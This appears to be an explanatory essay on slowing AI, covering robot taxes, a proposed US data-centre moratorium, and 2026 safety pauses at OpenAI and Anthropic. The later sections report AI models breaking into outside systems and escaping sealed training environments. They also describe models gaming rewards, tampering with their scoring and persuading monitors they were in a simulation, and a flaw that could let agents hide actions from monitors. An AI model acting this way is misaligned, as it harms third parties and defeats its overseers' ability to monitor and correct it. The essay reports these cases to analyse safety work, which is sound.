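Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that even a government that doesn't care about inequality has a reason to slow automation. Displaced workers earn little at first and more after they find a new occupation. They would like to borrow against that later income, but banks won't lend them enough. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so workers lose income when they can least afford to. The best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 years to 22.

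The table gives each model's main results for the United States, with gains and losses expressed as a permanent change in consumption. The figures for Rebelo and colleagues are from their 2020 revision.

| | Lehr and Restrepo | Rebelo and colleagues | Beraja and Zorzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at the start | 7% to 16% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Later tax | 2.5% by 2010 in the most cautious case | 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third | up to about 7% after ten years |
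| Time until the tax is close to zero | about 35 years or more | 30 years | 25 years |
| Gain for affected workers | 2 to 4 percentage points | up to 2.2% | 0.80% |
| Loss for other workers | 1 to 2 percentage points | up to about 2% | 0.19% |

The gain for society as a whole is small. Rebelo and colleagues estimate it at 0.21% and Beraja and Zorzi at 0.20%, or about $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had estimated 4% in a working paper of the same name, twenty times their later figure, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

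A robot tax that should be temporary may also be hard to end. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, the planner announces that support for routine workers will shrink, so that young people learn other skills. Some become routine workers anyway, and once they can no longer switch, she would prefer to break her promise and tax robots again to help them.

When Colombia opened to trade in 1990, its government first planned to lower tariffs gradually. According to Lehr and Restrepo, it then cut them within two years, partly for fear that opponents would block a slow reform. In their model, a much slower path would have been better. The speed Colombia chose would have been justified only if workers changed jobs at a rate of about 20% a year, and the estimated rate was 3%.

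### Paying workers instead

In all three models, the tax is a substitute for direct payments to the affected workers, which are hard to make without side effects. If the government could make such payments, it could let automation proceed at full speed and share out the gains, and there would be no case for the tax.

Aid for workers displaced by automation is hard to target, because an official would have to decide whether a particular bookkeeper lost her job to software, a recession or poor performance. Lehr and Restrepo note that certifying workers displaced by trade needs its own bureaucracy and is still subjective. Broad programmes avoid this problem, but they also reach the large majority who lost nothing to automation, some of whom respond by working less. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best response to automation therefore includes only a small expansion of the safety net, paid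 for by raising income tax rates by about one percentage point, and the automation tax stays almost unchanged. The existing safety net does make the best automation tax smaller and shorter-lived.

The other difficulty with compensation is its cost. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the average affected worker would need wage supplements worth $19,116 to gain as much as they would from the tax. That is only about three and a half months of average pay, but it adds up to roughly $1.1 trillion across the workforce of 1980. Existing programmes fall far short of that. Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. Still, compensation is less wasteful than its total cost makes it look, because most of the $1.1 trillion would move from some people to others, whereas a tax that slows automation also gives up some output.

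A newer model, *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), combines a tax with compensation. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces spending on every firm's products. If ten equal firms share a market and one firm's layoffs cut total spending by $100, that firm loses only $10 in sales. The best tax charges it for the $90 its rivals lose. Returning the money to the firms would restore their profits but give the displaced workers nothing, so the paper recommends spending it on the workers. It suggests income support at first and retraining later, because generous support alone might discourage people from looking for new work.

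Any such tax requires measuring automation inside each firm. The paper suggests that records of AI purchases could make this easier, but they don't show how a firm uses the AI. The same subscription can help one accountant work faster and replace another. Lehr and Restrepo say their results don't apply to technology that directly complements skilled workers, so a tax on all business use of AI would also fall on uses they see no reason to discourage.

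Governments have tried milder versions. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and Nevada taxed autonomous vehicles. Instead of a new tax, they would accept a temporary cut in subsidies or a rule that firms pay severance when automation causes layoffs.

### Slower adoption or slower invention

These models are about slowing the adoption of technology, not the training of more capable systems. Lehr and Restrepo compare the two and find that slowing technological progress is a much worse way to protect workers than slowing adoption.

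Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and a machine that does the same job costs $80. Competition pushes the worker's pay down to $80. A $10 tax on the machine raises its price to $90 and lets the worker earn $90. Now suppose there is no tax, but because progress is slower, the machine costs $90 to provide. The worker again earns $90. With the tax, the government collects $10 for every machine in use and can give it to someone. With slower progress, society instead uses up another $10 of resources on each machine, and nobody receives the money.

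Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if routine automation had progressed at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax or other policy to protect workers. If the government sets the best tax, faster progress always helps, because it can use the tax to reproduce the effects of slower progress whenever those are better.

So the conclusion doesn't carry over from adoption to development, at least for jobs like those in the calibration. It also doesn't count against slowing the training of AI models because they might be dangerous, since the economic model leaves that danger out. But protecting jobs adds little to the case for slowing training if a government can act on adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly is also only about adoption.

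Slowing AI development could be more useful than slowing routine automation. Lehr and Restrepo say that slower progress can help when untaxed technology causes large income gaps, when workers move slowly and when most of the improvement comes early. A sudden jump in AI capability could meet all three conditions. In numerical experiments, Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing automation brought larger benefits when the pay gap opened faster than it did in the American data.

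But a sudden jump could also make a small tax useless. Lehr and Restrepo assume that routine automation eventually cuts the cost of a task by about 30%. If AI can do an hour of work for $3 instead of $30, the cut is 90%. A 10% tax would then raise the price of AI to only $3.30, and firms would still replace the worker. Stopping them would take a tax of about 900%, and society would lose $27 in savings for every hour of work the tax protected.

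Rebelo and colleagues tested a case in which robots become cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015. The best tax on robots is 5.7% in the first decade, slightly higher than before, but only 0.2% in the second and zero in the third. By then, discouraging robot use is too costly, and the best policy in the model is for routine workers to work fewer hours and live partly on income support. This suggests that the faster AI becomes cheap, the more workers need income support and the less they gain from a long slowdown.

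All of this assumes that workers have other jobs to move to. In the calibrated models, automation raises pay in unaffected occupations, and workers gain by moving into them. If AI could do nearly every job within a few years, the clerk might retrain as a nurse just as demand for nurses fell. Extra time would then be useful mainly for setting up a permanent way to share income.

### Whether AI is already outpacing workers

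The August 2026 update of a Stanford study known as "Canaries", by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, also doesn't support the claim that mass unemployment has begun.

This pattern resembles the slow path in the example of 100 workers, where employers dismiss nobody and newcomers can't get hired. It fits the robot-tax models less well. Rebelo and colleagues assume that the young adapt easily by choosing another occupation, and their tax protects older workers who can't. If young workers are the first to suffer, they may need help starting a career in another field more than a tax that keeps older colleagues in their jobs. Someone who has just spent four years learning to program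 is in between, since she can still change fields but has already trained for this one.

American firms are adopting AI fairly steadily, a trend that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed in August 2026. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. This is at best a rough guide to job displacement, because a firm counts as a user whether it replaces half its staff or only drafts letters with a chatbot.

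The Census figures also suggest that a pause in training new models would do little for workers at first. Most firms don't yet use existing models, so adoption could keep rising for years without better ones. To slow displacement soon, a government would have to slow deployment. The case for doing so is weak while displacement is limited and adoption is gradual, but it would strengthen if the gap spread to older workers or firms began adopting AI much faster.

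### The proposed moratorium on data centres

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres for AI, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a House version. Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026) reports that the bill defines these data centres by physical features, including a power demand above 20 megawatts. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware to countries without similar laws.

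The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI. The conditions cover much more than jobs. Data centres must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, AI products must not harm working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", and the wealth AI creates must be shared with the American people. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* also lists rules on job displacement, federal oversight of AI and union labour in data centre construction among the conditions.

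Sanders argued that a moratorium would give people time to work out how AI could benefit working families and how to make it safe. He and Ocasio-Cortez also want time for research and public input, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. This democratic reason for slowing down doesn't depend on a forecast of unemployment, because people might want a say in how AI changes their work even if economists assured them that most people would end up better off.

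This moratorium would last until a new law explicitly lifted it, unlike Amazon's one-year moratorium on face recognition, which could expire before Congress acted. The AI industry would therefore have a strong reason to want that law. But the economic conditions set goals without specifying how to meet them. Congress could share the wealth from AI through a yearly payment to every citizen, a tax that funds wage insurance or public ownership of shares in AI companies. It would still have to choose one and set up an office to run it. If Congress couldn't agree, the moratorium would become a permanent ban on new capacity, even though it was meant to buy time.

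The moratorium shares a weakness that Lehr and Restrepo found in slower progress as a way to protect jobs. Current models could keep replacing workers because existing data centres could keep running. As demand grew, the fixed supply of computing power would become more expensive, which would slow adoption somewhat. But the extra money would go to the companies that already own data centres, whereas a tax on AI use could slow adoption just as much and fund wage insurance.

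Many supporters of the bill have reasons other than jobs. Mother Jones cites a Pew poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said data centres were bad for the environment and for home energy costs. House Democrats also emphasised electricity prices when they campaigned for the bill in November. These concerns make the coalition larger but less reliable for workers, because some supporters might be satisfied with a law that lowered their energy bills and did nothing about jobs. President Trump had already reached an agreement in March with Google, Microsoft and other companies that was meant to shield consumers from higher energy costs.

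The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WIBC that a moratorium would itself eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. It also said that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023. The second figure is of little use in judging this bill, because it covers existing data centres, including many unrelated to AI. The bill threatens construction jobs more directly. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, objected that "A moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026).

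When Sanders introduced the bill, Broadband Breakfast thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its prospects improved after the November elections, when Democrats won a large House majority and took control of the Senate. On 17 November, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee. But the Trump administration has pushed for more data centres, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

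States can act without Congress. By August, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centres and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, WNYC reported. Such limits can protect a state's electricity supply, but they can do much less for its workers, because a model running in Virginia can replace an office worker in New York.

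## Whether extra time produces safer systems

A two-week delay may give engineers enough time to repair a computer network, though it is too short to help a clerk who needs a new trade. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Each company then paused part of its work to make repairs, as Anthropic had already done once that spring. These pauses are the most direct evidence so far on whether extra time makes AI safer.

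### OpenAI's pauses

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored limited, more secure code execution, then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

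OpenAI used the time mainly for security. It put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models, cut more of its research off from the internet and removed shared services that an intruder might exploit. It also began to monitor previously unmonitored work. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. If an alert is serious and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) reported that, before these changes, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

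The new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A safeguard added during a short pause can therefore keep slowing development a little after work resumes.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. About three weeks later, another model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the summer's upgrades had proved insufficient.

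This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI spent much of it using teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. After the summer, it had removed many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October without any internet access.

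The September escape is evidence that the summer pause ended too early, or that OpenAI had not searched its systems hard enough before restarting. But the later pause uncovered in 11 days a class of weaknesses that the earlier one had missed. OpenAI also seems to have reacted much faster the second time. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause on the weekend of the escape, whereas OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

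OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, it could have installed them in its research clusters earlier, without stopping training or taking extra time to invent new protections. This evidence supports more careful engineering at least as much as it supports slowing down.

### Anthropic's freeze and its summer pauses

Anthropic's first pause of the year came before anyone knew about the break-ins. Its models learn from reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that are scored automatically. Some are faulty and reward cheating. In February, the company noticed Mythos Preview gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model.

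By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month in April while staff rebuilt the system and the review process. Staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned these to use only after fixing them.

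This applied the general argument for slowing AI on a small scale, because the company held back the work that creates risk until the checks could catch up. But one pause may not be enough. Suppose engineers add 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. A four-week freeze on new environments lets reviewers clear 320 from the backlog, but it returns to its old size 16 weeks after the freeze ends. To keep the backlog down, the company has to review faster or produce environments more slowly from then on. Anthropic's new process was better but not good enough. By August, the company had found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training.

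Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions this move alongside the company's response to the summer incidents, but by Anthropic's account it began in early April. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. But the main effect was on products, because teams stopped developing new features, so much of this security came from moving staff rather than delaying models.

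The April effort missed tests run by outside partners, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place. Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. In the meantime, it built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and it set stricter rules for partners. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training were running again. Some risky environments stayed on hold until someone could review them by hand or an improved monitor was ready.

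| Pause in 2026 | Length | What the company learned | What it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments | about a month from April | More than 10% of the environments were faulty | The faulty environments and the review process |
| OpenAI's summer pause | two weeks, longer for the largest run | Its monitoring left out much of its research | Barriers between systems, and wider monitoring |
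| Anthropic's summer pauses | several weeks for risky training | Its tests relied on a single layer of defence | Live blocking, and rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Almost all the remaining connections had weaknesses | Those weaknesses, and internet access during training |

In all four cases, the company used the time to learn about a specific weakness and then repair it. But Anthropic's summer pause also delayed cybersecurity tests, so the company learned less during that time about what new models could do.

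### Whether the models behave better

Most of these repairs improve the containment and monitoring around the models, which makes an accident less likely even if the models' own tendency to cause one has not changed. There is less evidence that the models themselves became safer.

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

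Those are big improvements, but the pause may have had little to do with them. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stages of training. A model can also pass every test and still misbehave occasionally. If OpenAI ran 100 of the tests based on Hugging Face, for example, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass them all about one time in twenty.

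The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to the next model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI did release a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use that month, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

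Anthropic's results are more mixed. Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident as a simulation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly for an Anthropic model, so the improvement looks larger than it would against a typical predecessor. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

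Anthropic has better evidence that its work on training environments matters. It further trained a model on 80 environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The model before this extra training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave as much.

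Unlike the pauses, this experiment compares the same model's test results before and after the change. It is strong evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It doesn't show how much danger the April freeze removed, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the faults, whereas ordinary training mixes them with many sound tasks.

With more time, Anthropic also came to a less favourable view of its models. In July, it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, and it now thinks that the models tended to misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were too willing to cause harm to finish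 a task.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of problems this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour did reduce the biased reasoning. Anthropic learned a lot from the investigation, but its findings about the models' motives have so far led to only a partial repair. A company can seal off a network in a few weeks because it knows what a sealed network looks like, but nobody knows as clearly what to change in a model that reasons its way into ignoring evidence.

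This difference matters for Amodei's plan to make AI safe through care and operational excellence. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build. The pauses of 2026 fit the claim about today's systems fairly well, but they cannot settle whether those standards are inadequate for future ones, because no one has yet had to contain a much more capable system.

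Employees at both companies do not describe safety as catching up. In November, Exame summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. It wrote that some unreleased models were more capable than any before them and harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models may never be released to the public.

### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them, and outsiders have checked only a little of it. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after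 security overhaul* (2026). METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with at least eight weeks of broad access to records and staff.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is even harder to check. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before starting. If the company isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

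Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the schedule changed, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is also only partial, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains.

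Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the fixes to the delay, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* only lists them among the company's recent measures, so some may predate the delay. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Fixing one flaw that lets a thief copy a model might protect it more than fixing 18,000 outdated settings.

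Even if every figure is accurate, there is no comparison group to show what OpenAI would have repaired in the same weeks if it had kept training. The break-in was frightening and embarrassing enough that the company would surely have moved engineers to security anyway. Isolating the effect of the pause would require a similar company that had a similar accident and made the same effort but kept training. Anthropic's reassignment in April is the closest case, and it suggests that a company can make real progress on security while most model training continues.

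Stopping was still justified in some cases. OpenAI could not reasonably have left its models running in clusters it had just found to be insecure. Such a pause gives a company time for repairs, and it also avoids an accident in the meantime, no matter how fast the repairs go.

The pauses were also much shorter than the one or two years that Amodei wants. In the earlier model of mitigation, with λ at 0.5 a year, a harmful technology has a 1.5% chance of becoming safe in 11 days and about a 6% chance in six weeks. Effects that small would not show up in the record of one summer. The security repairs went much faster than that rate implies, but most of the work on the AI models' motives did not, so the speed of one is a poor guide to the speed of the other.

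### Giving defenders a head start

Slowing deployment can also give defenders time to secure their software. From April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outside defenders had the model for roughly the last two of those four months.

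A head start helps defenders only if they fix software flaws in time. Finding a flaw doesn't reduce the danger until someone writes a fix, publishes it and gets it installed on the computers at risk. An AI model can greatly speed up the search for flaws without helping much with the later steps, which depend on volunteers who maintain free software, on suppliers, and on hospitals that can't switch off a machine whenever they like.

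In a hypothetical example, defenders find flaws at a steady rate during the head start, and each flaw takes an average of three months from discovery to installed fix, with the same chance of completion every day. After two months, they would have repaired 27% of the flaws they had found, and after four months, 45%. If the average repair took only one month, they would have repaired 57% after two months. Repairing flaws three times as fast would therefore increase the repaired share more than doubling the head start would.

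If the model in this example found twice as many flaws, the percentages would stay the same, but twice as many known flaws would still be open when the head start ended. That may be no worse than leaving them undiscovered, since attackers with a similar model might find them anyway. But it makes the number of flaws found a poor measure of how much safer people are.

During the September pause, OpenAI's agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program that runs inside much of the web's software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't publish corrected versions until OpenAI told them about the danger. Users kept the faulty version in the meantime. The extra months protected almost nobody, because no one had a reason to hurry until they learned what the mistake could do.

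OpenAI later used a similar approach for Astra, which found two previously unknown flaws during a single evaluation. A small group of testers gets the model's most advanced hacking abilities first, then a wider group of defenders does. Everyone else gets a version with stricter limits. OpenAI warns that these limits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems. A staged release can therefore slow down defenders outside those two groups. A small hospital's only technician is less likely to be included than a large bank's security team.

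### When AI does the safety work

AI systems did much of the safety work described above. OpenAI used agents to attack its own defences, and it expects models to do most security work soon. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, an automated scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending five minutes on each of those and working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 400 years to review them all.

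If AI makes safety research faster, each month of delay allows more of it. But AI also speeds up the development of new models. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to UNN. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to develop without AI and the next model takes 6, so the company has to wait 6 months for the safeguard. If AI doubles the speed of both, they take 6 months and 3, and the wait falls to 3 months, but the company still has to develop the model at half the speed it could.

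Slowing AI can also delay a model that would speed up safety research. Suppose again that a safeguard takes 12 months and the model it is meant to control is 6 months away, but that this model would double the speed of safety research. Without a delay, researchers do half of the work before the model arrives and finish the rest in 3 more months, so the safeguard is 3 months late. If the company trains the model 3 months later, the safeguard is still a month and a half late, because the faster research also starts later. The safeguard is ready in time only if the company delays training by the full 6 months.

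The company could instead train the model on schedule and use it only for safety research until the safeguard is ready, which would take only 3 months. If the model made safety research four times as fast, this wait would fall to 6 weeks, but having the safeguard ready in advance would still require delaying training by 6 months. As in Bostrom's model, an AI that speeds up safety research makes it more attractive to hold back a finished system than to postpone building it.

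Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait during which safety researchers can use a new model but capability researchers can't. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. Some work is hard to classify. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model safer, but may also make it better at those tasks.

The plan's bigger weakness is that using a dangerous model for safety research can itself cause harm, as the tests behind the 2026 break-ins did. A company that wants its newest model to help with this research needs secure systems before it trains the model. This is one reason to fix security early, even for someone who would save most of the extra time for later.

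A pause can also halt the AI models that help with safety research. When OpenAI halted work in its research clusters, some of its safety and alignment research had to wait for new security measures. OpenAI reduced the delay by moving this work to the secure systems first. A rule that switched off the most capable models for everyone would be worse for safety research than one that let this work continue in a sealed environment.

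AI assistants also make mistakes. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after it has acted, would have caught the company's past incidents. They missed the most serious one because the model's argument that it was in a simulation convinced them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. But the failure is worrying because a more persuasive model might fool more of the systems that check it.

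Human review also remains a bottleneck. In Anthropic's training system, software could flag a faulty environment, but a person had to judge whether the warning was right. A faster AI assistant can't shorten that step. The company could let AI make these judgments too, but it would then need another way to find out when the AI was wrong.

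## Whether a slowdown lasts once rivals respond

If Anthropic postpones its next model, OpenAI can still release its own. How much a developer can achieve by slowing down alone depends on its lead time, the number of months it is ahead of the next developer. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops for a year just before it reaches a dangerous capability. If the next company carries on as before, it reaches that capability four months later. The year-long pause then delays the capability by only four months and leaves a company that didn't stop in the lead.

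Working more slowly has the same limit. Suppose the leader, still four months ahead, halves its speed. A capability three months away then takes it six months, and its rival would need seven, so the world gains three months. A capability a year away would take the leader two years, but the rival would reach it in 16 months, so the world again gains only four months.

Slowing down can gain the leader more time than its lead over rivals only if it changes what they do. Rivals might also slow down if they have been copying the leader's released models or hurrying to keep up. Or they might speed up because they could now take first place. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect little from a pause by one laboratory, because they think it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they want.

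### How far ahead the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score that can be used to estimate leads in months. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate for the same generation of models.

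| Lead | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States over China, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier over DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Frontier over DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek, in CFR |
| Closed over open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

Leads between American companies can be much shorter. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI's o1 took first place in December 2024 and kept it for three and a half months. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 overtook it. That order is uncertain, because the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes the scores of both OpenAI models. The list also uses release dates, so it doesn't count models while companies keep them private, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months.

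The size of a lead depends on how people measure it. Closed models are 8 points ahead of open-weight ones on Epoch AI's scale. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Part of the difference may be because companies release models in jumps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the gap varies depending on whether one compares a trailing model with the next frontier model above it, compares it with the next one below it, or fits smooth lines through both groups.

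Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. How long a lead that is depends on how fast scores are rising. A gap of 2.7 points is about 11 months on a test where the best score rises by three percentage points a year, but about three months where it rises by ten. CFR suggests that American companies may be pulling away because they use AI to develop their next models.

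On these estimates, a slowdown by one company gains a few weeks to a few months. A slowdown by every American company gains perhaps seven or eight months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. Gaining more time would require the followers to slow down too.

### Freezing computing power

A slowdown could include rivals by limiting something that every developer needs. Very few suppliers make the chips for training large models, so governments could try to stop the growth of computing power everywhere. Algorithms would still improve, though, and get more capability out of the same chips.

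Suppose the computing power used for training grows 5 times a year, and better algorithms make it go 3 times as far. Together they multiply effective computing power by 15. A freeze on computing power leaves only the factor of 3. Because these factors multiply, the remaining speed is a ratio of logarithms:

log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41

Development would continue at 41% of its usual speed, so a level that was two years away would arrive in about 4.9 years. If algorithms contribute a factor of 6 instead, development would continue at log 6 / log 30, or 53%, of its usual speed, and the same level would arrive in about 3.8 years.

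Computing power is usually estimated to grow by a factor of four to five a year, and algorithms to improve by a factor of about three. If computing power grows by a factor of four, the wait is 4.5 years instead of 4.9. But these estimates date from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's scale has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Reasoning was largely an advance in training methods, though it also uses a lot of computing power. The data aren't enough to determine how much algorithms now contribute, but they make the higher figure of 6 for algorithms more plausible.

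The calculation also leaves out the dependence of algorithms on computing power. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Favaro and Clark write that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that resources determine how many experiments a company can run. If a freeze on chips reduced the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to twofold, reaching the level otherwise two years away would take 7.8 years.

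AI could instead shorten the delay from a freeze by speeding up algorithmic progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, a figure Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. If AI only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, making the yearly gain 9-fold instead of 3-fold, the dangerous level would arrive in 1.4 years without a freeze and 2.5 years with one. The freeze would then gain about a year instead of nearly three.

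The effect also depends on what the rule limits. If it limits only the largest training run, companies can put their new chips into experiments, and algorithms may improve almost as fast as before. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict both training runs and experiments, but also hospitals and banks that use existing models.

### When the lost time comes back

A slowdown can also fail after it ends, if an overhang of chips, algorithms and money gives the lost time back.

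In the earlier example of training runs that double every year, danger begins at 1,000 units. Without a limit, the largest run reaches 400 units in year 2, 800 in year 3 and 1,600 in year 4. If all companies pause from year 2 to year 4 but data centres keep growing, the first run after the pause can use 1,600 units. The danger still arrives in year 4, and the companies have jumped from 400 units to 1,600 without a year to study the faults of an 800-unit model. If data centres had stopped growing too, the pause would have delayed the danger by two years.

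Some evidence supports this worry. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic's staff have far more ideas than they can pursue, so delaying a large training run would still leave them plenty to test on a smaller scale. The company is continuing such experiments while it postpones its next model.

Their description of progress also suggests that developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause. If developers learn by scaling up and fixing what breaks, a company that skips a step may hit several problems at once, and its first very large training run may fail. A long pause would give companies less reason to buy chips they can't use for training. No pause so far has covered the whole industry or lasted more than weeks, so nobody has measured how much of the lost time developers would recover. If they recovered half, a two-year pause would gain one year.

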